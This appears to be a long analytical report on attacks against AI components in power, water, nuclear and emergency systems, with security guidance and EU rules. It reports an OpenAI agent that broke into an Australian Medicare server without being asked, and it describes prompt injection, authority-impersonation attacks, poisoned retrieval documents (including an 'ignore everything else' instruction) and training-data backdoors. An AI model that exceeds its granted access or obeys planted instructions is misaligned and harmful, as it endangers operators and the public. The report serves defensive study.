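These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Someone might still use one in a control room because it can run on a local computer without an internet connection. Choosing a model for privacy could therefore make prompt injection more likely to succeed.

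*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of up to ten messages on a team of agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. Five copies of the same model played the senior operator, the reactor and turbine operators, a field operator and a safety adviser. The attacker could pose as an outsider, a manager or a supplier, or control another AI system that the team consulted. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

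When the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. When an attacking model instead wrote attacks for the team under attack, adapting each message to the response it had received, 23.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The two sets of attacks differ in other ways, but the replay rate of about 10% is clearly not an upper limit. It is also not an estimate for a real reactor, because the plant was a simple text simulation and a set of rules stood in for the human who approved major actions.

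Pretending to have authority was the most effective strategy in the adaptive attacks, succeeding 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attempts to extract hidden instructions from the agents rarely led to the loss of a safety function.

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the four models failed on different attacks. None of the 149 replayed attacks defeated all four, while 50 defeated at least one. But if each model failed independently at its measured rate, the result would be similar, with about 55 attacks defeating at least one model and almost certainly none defeating all four. Each model also faced each attack only once, so two runs of the same model might have differed too. The result supports getting a second opinion, but does not show that it has to come from a different model.

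Newer models did much better in a study of a local power grid with many solar panels. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) gave Claude agents requests to let solar systems export more power. The agents had to approve, reduce, reject or pass on each request. Approving an unsafe request would push the voltage over its limit by at most 1.5% of the normal value. An attacker had falsified the solar systems' readings so that the unsafe requests looked safe, much as in the false-data attacks on state estimation. But the agents could also read customers' smart meters, which the attacker didn't control.

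A simple program that trusted the falsified estimate approved every unsafe request. The agents usually checked the meters without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the limit. Xia then added a note from the company managing the solar systems, saying that verification was not required. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet 5.5 approved one, and Opus 5.5 approved none.

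Xia concludes that one sentence stopped two of the three models from doing the check. The evidence for Sonnet is weak because it made only one mistake, and it still read 12 meters beforehand, though the wrong ones. Even for Haiku, two cases are too few to measure how much the note mattered. The attacker also did not adjust the note to the agents' responses.

### What general benchmarks can tell operators

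Most measurements of prompt injection come from agents that handle emails, web pages or software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on leading models in general tests with several tools, and 50 to 80% of the time on commercial coding agents.

The basic weakness should transfer to maintenance assistants, since they also receive trusted and untrusted text together, but the percentages should not. An attacker can put text on a public web page much more easily than in a utility's maintenance archive, but a utility may keep the same model for years after its developer has released a more resistant one. Coding agents are probably the closest comparison for assistants that write controller code, because both read other people's documents and produce programs.

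The results on infrastructure also vary too much for an operator to rely on any one of them. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 82.5% of runs with small models in Shayoni and colleagues' tests, but at most three of 87 unsafe requests got past the Claude agents with Xia's note. The models, tasks and attacks all differed, so the gap does not measure progress between models. An operator would have to test its own planned combination of model, instructions and tools.

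The US Department of Energy has built a testbed named Stormbreaker for evaluating language models and AI agents. According to its announcement, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task progressively harder until the model fails. The announcement included no results.

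### Poisoned documents and training data

The pump example assumed that the software would retrieve the planted note. An attacker can improve the odds by filling the note with words that operators are likely to use in their questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a single malicious document in 11 document collections with 11 language models. The document contained an instruction to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". Once the document was retrieved, nearly every model reliably followed the instruction, regardless of the model's size. The paper therefore treats retrieval as the main point of failure.

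An attack that forces the model to answer "Yes" is easy to measure, but that answer would look strange for most of an operator's questions. An attacker can also plant a falsehood, such as the wrong maximum pressure for a boiler, without giving the model any instruction, which is often called knowledge poisoning. Separating data from instructions would not stop this attack, because the false pressure is data. If the archive also holds the correct manual, the model may detect the contradiction, so the attacker may plant several documents that agree with one another.

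*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two defences that others have proposed. One uses a language model to measure how unusual a text is, which may expose strings of odd words but probably not a fluent maintenance note. The other rewrites each question before the search, so a document tuned to the expected wording is less likely to match. A utility can also record who added each document and when, and let only a few people change operating limits. Military analysts can't control who writes captured documents, but they can store them separately from their own orders and manuals.

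An attacker can also poison a language model's training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained a short trigger phrase followed by random text. After training, the models produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and otherwise worked normally.

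The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, yet poisoning it took about the same number of documents. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. One person could write that many web pages, but would still have to get them into the training data and past any filters.

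A backdoor that makes an assistant produce gibberish is a mild form of sabotage. If an attacker put the trigger in a log, the assistant's summary would be unreadable, and operators would know to read the log themselves. The experiment did not show that 250 documents could make an assistant hide a particular fault or issue a dangerous command, or that 250 would be enough for much larger models. Most attackers would find it simpler to plant a document in the archive, which would also let them tell a more specific lie. But a backdoor's trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase, which a filter that searches incoming documents for instructions would miss.

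Models that an operator trains further on its own documents need separate precautions. Latitude Media reports that Genie's models were trained on CAISO's dictionary. A collection like this is tiny compared with the data used to train a language model from scratch, so people can review it line by line.

### Separating data from instructions

Developers can tell a model which text to distrust, for example by putting markers around retrieved documents. Shayoni and colleagues compared this with several other defences. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an unsafe action.

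| Defence | Crude attacks | Plausible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety rules in the model's instructions | 13.4% | 37.8% |
| Added safety reminders | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by a model that doesn't see the untrusted text | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Block on the tool that changes configurations | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against official approval records | 0% | 0% |

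Markers helped on average, but results differed widely between models. With markers, Llama 3.1 chose an unsafe tool in 1.25% of runs and Qwen 2.5 in 48.75%. An operator who switches models therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if the instructions and markers stay the same.

Separating data from instructions is not enough to stop attacks that rely on plausible false claims. A ticket can say "the manager has approved this change" without containing an instruction. Even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would need information from outside the ticket to determine whether the claim was true.

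### Limiting the tools

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. The simplest way for an operator to apply it is to remove the dangerous tool. When Shayoni and colleagues blocked the tool that changes configurations, unsafe actions fell to 5%, but in 30 further runs the agents could not make any of the legitimate changes. The agents could also still request the network's layout with another tool, and an attacker planning a later intrusion might want that information more than a configuration change.

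The check against approval records solved both problems. It allowed a change only if an official record listed the same device, tool and change, and the approved time had not expired. No attack succeeded, and all 30 legitimate changes went through. This is not very surprising, because the researchers assumed that the attacker could not alter the records, and none of the attacks had a matching approval. The result shows that the rule works as designed, but not that a real approval database would be secure or that every change a manager approves is safe.

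### Approving actions

A second agent can review what the first one proposes, but it may be open to the same persuasion. In one of Lee and colleagues' setups, adding a safety adviser cut the attack success rate for the GPT-5.4 mini team from 20.8% to 1.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many false requests from supposed authorities that the other adviser had vetoed. Each rate comes from 72 attacks, so chance could explain the increase for Haiku, but it is a less likely explanation for the large improvement with GPT-5.4 mini. Even so, an operator can't assume that another model would bring the same benefit.

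An ordinary program can instead simulate each action the assistant proposes and block it if the grid would exceed its limits. The program doesn't read the text an attacker has planted, so that text can't influence it. Rafy tested this check on a small simulated grid, using a random program in place of a language model. The check blocked all 421 unsafe proposals, but this was almost guaranteed because Rafy had used the same grid model to decide which proposals were unsafe. When the power lines' real limits were 20% lower than the grid model assumed, the check let through 30% of the unsafe actions.

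An attacker can exploit this dependence on accurate data. In Xia's study, a similar check used the same falsified solar readings as the agents and approved 95% of unsafe requests. Xia's alternative takes a voltage reading $y$ from a meter outside the attacker's control, adds the predicted rise $\Delta v$, and approves the request only if

$$y + \Delta v \le V_{\max}.$$

Suppose the voltage limit is 1.05 times the normal value and a request would raise the voltage by 0.015 times the normal value. The ordinary check adds this to the falsified estimate of 1.03, gets 1.045, and approves the request. The new check adds it to the meter reading of 1.04, gets 1.055, and rejects the request.

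With four such meters and a small trial increase before the full one, the new check approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. Attackers who knew the check's design got 87% of unsafe requests through by falsifying the solar systems' reported output, which made the predicted rise too small. Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own settings instead, and the best attack then succeeded 20% of the time.

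Human approval has the same weakness if the person sees only the assistant's summary. If an operator postpones work on pump 3 because the assistant reports no fault, the operator has accepted the attacker's claim without checking it. The software could show the original note beside the summary so that the operator can see the planted sentence. Operators can't read every source when alarms arrive every 3.6 seconds, but they could read the sources for the much smaller number of actions that change equipment.

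## What has happened outside the laboratory

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in experiments. AI has played a part in several real intrusions since late 2025, mostly as the intruder's tool. In one case, an AI agent broke into a government server without being asked to. But there seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker fooling or poisoning a learned component in a power grid, water plant, weather service, emergency call centre or armed force.

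| Event | Role of AI | Furthest confirmed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | Tool | Attacker controlled office systems but failed to log in to a gateway to the plant |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Tool | Attackers read and wrote controller data; no reported disruption |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unintended actor | Agent read non-public files |
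| Picture of a ruined bridge in Lancaster, December 2025 | Tool, if AI was involved | Trains stopped for about an hour and a half |
| Attack on water utilities in Minnesota, July 2026 | None publicly known | Disruption in more than 30 communities |

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organizations and a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of files from the campaign and asked Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems, to examine the attack on the utility.

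In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos examines more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. A second program, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days.

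The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant's equipment and the office systems. Dragos says the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and a possible route to the plant. The server's login page required only a password. Claude consulted the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others suited to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

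This evidence is unusually good because Gambit recovered the attacker's own tools. How much the AI helped is less clear. Dragos says the AI cut days or weeks of programming to hours, but nobody ran the same intrusion without AI for comparison. Dragos, which sells software that monitors industrial networks, also concludes that utilities need such monitoring because preventive measures are no longer enough. In Monterrey, though, a preventive measure worked, because the attacker couldn't guess the password.

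Dragos also makes claims that are less helpful to its business. It says that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models offer no new techniques against industrial equipment. The models did help an intruder who knew little about such equipment to find it.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 (NSA, 2026), the US National Security Agency and four other agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, which run pumps, valves and other machinery. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) says that attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and use AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws. They disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The main targets include energy, water, chemical and food companies.

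The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and preparation, and report no disruption. But the techniques they list include reading the controllers' memory and also writing to it, possibly as a test or to prepare for later sabotage. Writing to a controller is more serious than reading from it, even if the change doesn't last.

The advisory does not name the attackers or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The attackers' own records, like those that Gambit recovered, would be stronger evidence than the style of the code. Whether or not AI wrote the scripts, the targets are conventional controllers that follow written rules. The recommended defences are conventional too, such as installing updates, setting passwords and disconnecting controllers from the internet.

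### Booz Allen's tests

On 6 October 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from tests in which AI models attacked industrial equipment, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The tests took place in an isolated laboratory that imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Staff told the models which parts of the network to examine and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect.

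Frontier AI models achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen set for attacks on operational technology (OT). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In another test, a model found a robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it.

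The test of the supervisory software most closely resembles the attacks in earlier sections. A model first altered the wrong version of the operators' display. When the screens didn't change, it found the version in use and took over the display. The gateway behind the display had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every controller the model had identified. An intruder at the gateway could send commands to the controllers and falsify what the operators saw.

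Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that nobody tested whether this would deceive a real operator. The model inferred that it could falsify the readings, but it instead took over the whole screen. Operators would notice that at once, whereas a believable but false tank level would be much harder to spot.

Some defences worked for a time, but the models often found another way. Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting once prevented a motor from being started remotely. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, so the results may not apply to plants that have changed those passwords and require authentication for commands.

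Booz Allen chose the network, the objectives and the rules, and it has not named the two models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly. The 16 minutes is the time from a single run, not a typical time. The approval rule makes the results harder to interpret, because a reviewer can slow a model down but can also prevent a mistake that would end the attack.

The company also has a commercial interest in the threat. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, it sells a product that lures AI attackers toward decoys, and it says its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests. It has also called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they are ready for AI-enabled attacks, which would probably bring it customers.

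Frenos, another security company, tested whether 10 models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign model reached 36.2% and the best US model 5.2%. But the models worked from information that Frenos supplied, and they sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so a high planning score is weak evidence that a model could carry out the attack.

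### Independent evidence on intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, published results on 1 December 2026 from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The goal was to recover the password hash of an administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

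The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy imitated a research company's Windows network, not a power plant. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or get past a capable security team.

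The result makes Dragos' assessment from earlier in the year look less reassuring. The models in Monterrey relied on known techniques, but those in Zero Energy devised new ones when they got stuck. They did this on office systems, however, so it is unclear whether they could do the same against industrial controllers.

Defenders can use the same abilities. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and did so in far less time than usual.

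### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server while researching medical spending at the company's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

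Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or kept access to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider breach of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

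No one had attacked OpenAI's agent or told it to break in. Government staff still had to investigate the break-in like any other intrusion through a flaw in ordinary software. The portal only publishes statistics, so a breach there would not by itself interrupt medical care.

The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, and it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

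### Has anyone attacked a learned component?

Neither of two public collections, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, appears to contain a confirmed attack on a machine-learning component in the services covered here. ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies, and the database collects reports of harm involving AI. The real attacks in NIST's taxonomy hit targets such as a phishing detector, a spam filter and a chatbot.

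The closest candidate for a real-world attack may come from the war in Ukraine. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. An official at US Central Command later said that tyres could make it hard for computer-vision models to recognize an aircraft. If that was the purpose, the tyres were a cheap evasion attack. There is no public evidence that they caused a weapon to miss.

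Incident databases can also mislead readers about what is under attack. *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), the entry on Monterrey in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary based on an article. The monitor counts the case as an AI incident because the attackers used AI. More entries like this would not show that attacks on learned components were becoming more common. A database that relies on articles also can't include attacks that went unnoticed or unreported.

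No confirmed attacks are public, and one of several possible reasons is that there have been few targets. This is plausible for machine-learning alarms in water plants and machine-learning detectors in grid control rooms, which researchers have mostly tested on simulations and small testbeds. It is less convincing for forecasting electricity demand and weather, where operators already use machine-learning models.

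Attackers also have easier options than targeting machine-learning components. A coordinated attack on 26 and 27 July 2026 disrupted water and wastewater services in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Help Net Security reports that over six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. Attackers who can do this much damage have little reason to study a plant's anomaly detector, and the plant may not have one.

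Some attacks may have happened without being detected. Dragos estimates that owners can see what is happening on only 30% of industrial networks, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Releases 2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review Report*. Owners usually discover an intrusion only when the physical process behaves abnormally, but the concealment attacks on water plants make an abnormal process look normal. A falsified demand forecast might look like an ordinary bad forecast, which few operators would investigate as a crime.

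Secrecy also limits what is known, although its effect is hard to measure. The disruption in Minnesota affected more than 30 communities, but only four cities had publicly disclosed attacks when Tenable described them. An operator could much more easily conceal that its model had given a few wrong answers. Armed forces have even stronger reasons not to reveal that an enemy fooled their equipment.

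A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. If each attack independently has a chance $q$ of becoming public, the chance that none of $n$ attacks does is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each attack has a 10% chance of becoming public ($q$ = 10%), five attacks would all stay secret 59% of the time, but 30 attacks would do so only 4% of the time. At that rate, the lack of public cases is evidence against a large wave of attacks, but not against a handful. If $q$ is only 1%, even 30 attacks would all stay secret 74% of the time.

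Attackers' easier options probably best explain the lack of known attacks on machine-learning components in water plants and power grids, because many recent attacks on such systems succeeded without fooling a model. Undetected attacks are a bigger concern for forecasts, where a wrong output caused by an attack looks much like an ordinary error.

### What easier intrusion changes

Many of the laboratory attacks start with the attacker already in control of meters, sensors or stored data. The studies then measure how often the attack fools the model. For an operator, the risk is roughly

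$$p = p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{fool}},$$

where $p_{\text{access}}$ is the chance that an attacker gains the necessary access and $p_{\text{fool}}$ is the success rate measured in the laboratory. Suppose an attack on a grid detector works 84% of the time and an intruder has a 1% chance of reaching the sensors in a given year. The yearly risk is then 0.84%. If AI raises the chance of access to 10%, the risk becomes 8.4%, although the detector is no weaker than before.

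This assumes that every attacker who gets in would try to fool the model. As on the grid, an attacker who can operate the equipment directly may need to fool the model only when the damage takes time, for example when a pump must run outside its limits for days before it fails. Booz Allen's gateway would suit such an attacker because it offered control of the devices and a way to falsify their readings.

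Such an attacker also needs records of normal operation to replay or to train a model on. An intruder who gets in and acts within 16 minutes has no time to record them, but might be able to copy them from the plant's archive. An intruder who stays for weeks could collect them by reading the controllers. The agencies' advisory describes attackers who read controller data to understand their targets, but it does not report anyone using the data to train a model.

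AI could also lower the skill needed to attack a machine-learning model. In Monterrey, Claude wrote and repeatedly improved a large intrusion program for an attacker who showed little knowledge of industrial systems. Training a small neural network on recorded sensor readings is a fairly routine programming task by comparison, so AI should also be able to help with concealment attacks. No attacker is publicly known to have used it this way.

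Easier intrusion should matter first for data kept on ordinary office networks, like the one in the AI Security Institute's test. These networks often hold maintenance notes that assistants search, archives used for retraining and temperature data to be fed into a demand model. Easier intrusion makes no difference to attacks that don't require it, such as covering a vehicle or flooding a call centre with false calls.

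## Security rules before deployment

Operators have the most control over a learned component before they install it, when they can still choose which data it receives, what its output can change, and whether the plant needs it at all. These choices are the main subject of the guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that CISA and agencies from six other countries issued on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary, but in the European Union some learned components in infrastructure and emergency services will have to meet legal requirements from 2 December 2027.

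### Does the plant need a model?

CISA and its partners tell operators to consider established tools before AI. A model adds hardware, software and data connections that an attacker can target and the operator has to maintain. When the NSA (2025), one of the partners, announced the guidance, it advised operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies illustrate the decision with a fictional company that loses money to generator failures. The company wants a model that predicts failures 30 days ahead from sensor readings and maintenance records. It will call the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how productively a machine runs, rises by 10%. The company must also protect the data, log any access to it, keep data transfer below 80% of network capacity, and keep false alarms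 rare.

"Rare" has to be defined as a number, and the agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones. Suppose the company has 20 generators, each fails once every five years, and the model checks each one daily. That makes 7,300 checks and four failures a year. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model raises about 73 false alarms, so even if it catches all four failures, only about one alarm in 19 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.05%.

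The company would also struggle to tell whether the project had worked. If downtime is proportional to the number of failures, a 25% cut in downtime means three failures a year instead of four. But if the average stayed at four, chance alone would produce three or fewer in 43% of years. A fixed limit on vibration might also do as well as the model, but the example doesn't include that comparison.

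The only risk the example lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A saboteur would probably prefer that the model miss a failing generator. They could cause this by falsifying vibration readings, or by altering maintenance records so that the model learns to treat early signs of failure as normal. The agencies recommend threat models that cover such attacks, but their example doesn't include one.

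### Sending data out of the plant

A model that predicts failures needs the plant's data but not access to its controllers. If the model's server logs in to the control network to collect readings, anyone who takes over that server may be able to use the same connection. CISA and its partners therefore prefer a "push" design, in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to that network. In the generator example, a computer inside the plant could send a file of readings to an office server every hour. The model would process the file there, and a planner would read the model's recommendation and schedule the repair.

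In Monterrey, only a password protected the server between the office systems and the plant. If data could travel only out of the plant, an attacker who guessed that password should have been able to read the plant's data but not send it commands.

A push design protects the plant from the AI system, but false readings from the plant can still reach the AI system. The design also puts a copy of the plant's data somewhere that is probably easier to break into. The agencies warn that attackers can use a central store of operating data to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. The store would also hold the recordings of normal operation that attackers need to hide an attack from a learned alarm. The company can reduce this risk by sending only summaries, such as hourly averages, if the model works well enough with them.

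The design works better for models that give advice than for models that control equipment. A model that adjusts a generator every second has to send commands back into the plant. The agencies advise operators to limit this kind of control unless a person can intervene, since a problem may escalate before anyone notices it.

### Component lists and an off switch

Some industrial devices come with AI built in, so an operator may own a machine-learning component without having chosen one. CISA and its partners want operators to require vendors by contract to disclose AI features, say where the models run, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. If researchers discover a backdoor in a widely used pretrained model, an operator with these lists can quickly check which of its devices contain that model.

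A component list can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has found. The list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so an operator who wants to know about a model's training data will probably have to ask separately. A G7 working group has discussed adding items specific to AI.

The agencies also want the operator to control when AI features are on or off. If an update makes the failure predictions erratic, the company should be able to switch them off and keep the generator running under its ordinary controls. Some devices may not work properly without their AI features, so the company should test a device with those features off before buying it.

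Vendors should also warn customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The usual practice of disclosing software flaws is not enough, because a model can be easy to fool even when its code has no bug. Operators may want to forbid vendors from training models on their data, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

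A national grid company can insist on such terms, but a small town's waterworks may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The guidance offers little help to a customer whose vendor refuses.

### Testing away from the live plant

A mistake during a test on a running generator could shut it down. CISA and its partners recommend testing first in simple simulations, which are quick to repeat, then on realistic test equipment that includes real controllers, and only then in the live plant. The company could first test the generator model on recordings of past failures and finish by running it alongside the existing maintenance schedule, without acting on its predictions.

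Failures are so rare that even a perfect result on these tests would leave considerable doubt about the model. Five years of records from 20 generators would contain about 20 failures, and a model that misses 14% of failures would still have a 5% chance ($0.86^{20}$) of catching all 20.

Ordinary recordings also don't show how the model responds to an attacker. The agencies recommend regular red teaming, but they don't specify how strong the attacks should be or how many the model should withstand. The company could use the readings from each past failure to measure how many sensors an attacker would have to falsify, and by how much, to make the model miss the failure. If falsifying one sensor were enough to hide six of the 20 failures, for example, the company would know to protect that sensor.

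### Keeping a record

Operators should log a model's inputs and outputs with the time of each, and give the AI its own identity in the logs to distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. If a generator fails without warning, investigators can feed the logged readings into a saved copy of the model. If the copy's output differs from the logged output, an update or tampering may have changed the model in use. If the outputs match, the model may have made an ordinary mistake or received false readings, and investigators need an independent measurement to find out which.

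CISA and its partners also suggest monitoring the model's predictions with statistical process control, which flags values outside their normal range. This would catch a sudden rise in predicted failures, but probably not an attacker who hides a failure, because "no repair needed" is the model's normal output. The agencies' advice to train staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses, is more useful here, since an attacker can't easily falsify what a technician hears, such as a grinding bearing.

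### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where safety means preventing physical harm to people and property, mainly because the models are unreliable. A language model can give a false but plausible answer, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An engineer can test a simple safety rule by repeating the conditions that should trigger it, but one correct answer from a language model is much weaker evidence that the next one will be correct. An attacker could also influence the answer through prompt injection.

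In the generator example, a language model could search old repair reports, but a person should decide whether a generator with a worn bearing can keep running. This separation is hard to maintain because a planner who reads only the model's summary has in effect delegated the decision to the model.

### Advice without measurements

The guidance contains no test results for any of these measures. Its 25%, 15% and 10% figures are targets for a fictional company. Some of the advice hardly needs a trial, since removing an inbound connection stops attacks that depend on it. The value of human oversight is much less certain, because alerts from an accurate model made little difference to dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial. CISA and its partners also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

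Five of the six companies the agencies thank by name sell network or security products, and such companies benefit when operators buy more monitoring. But the advice to consider simpler tools first could reduce vendors' sales.

Other guidance covers parts of the same problem:

- *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025, deals with the data used to train and run models. It recommends recording where data came from and using cryptographic hashes, a kind of checksum, to detect later changes. A hash would expose someone who edited last year's generator readings in the archive. It would not expose a sensor that reported false readings in the first place.
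- The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements that cover an AI system from its design to the end of its life. CISA and its partners recommend ETSI's standards, but caution that current international standards for AI are mostly written with office IT in mind.
- CISA's April 2026 guide concerns zero trust in OT. Zero trust means checking each user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It can stop a stolen office account from reaching a controller, but an authorized sensor can still send false readings.
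- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a general method for managing the risks of AI. CISA and its partners refer operators to it once they have decided that they need a model.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its main security requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In emergency services, they include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or decide which calls get help first. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover most of the target-detection models discussed earlier.

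The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines the intended purpose. A system used only to improve efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

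The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of what this means for utilities and transport, and the Commission has published a similar list for emergency services. The table lists the examples closest to the systems discussed here.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Monitoring water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
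| Gas | No example given | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning operators of likely outages; watching the network for intruders |
| Emergency services | Ranking calls by urgency; listening for signs of a life-threatening emergency; setting priorities for dispatch | Transcribing calls; general disaster forecasting |

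These examples are based on draft guidelines and may change. The Commission's public consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

The generator model would probably not be high-risk. The European Commission excludes the similar gas-pipeline tool because it doesn't control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

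Demand forecasting is a more important exclusion, because grid operators already use machine-learning models for it and an attacker can distort their forecasts by manipulating temperature data. The Commission reasons that other systems handle the core safety functions. But it gives a similar answer for grid-imbalance forecasts, even though it acknowledges that errors in them can affect grid stability.

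A grid anomaly detector is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. The same software could do both jobs, and the provider defines its intended purpose, so the provider has a reason to describe it as merely advisory. The test of whether a failure would endanger people limits the provider's ability to do this.

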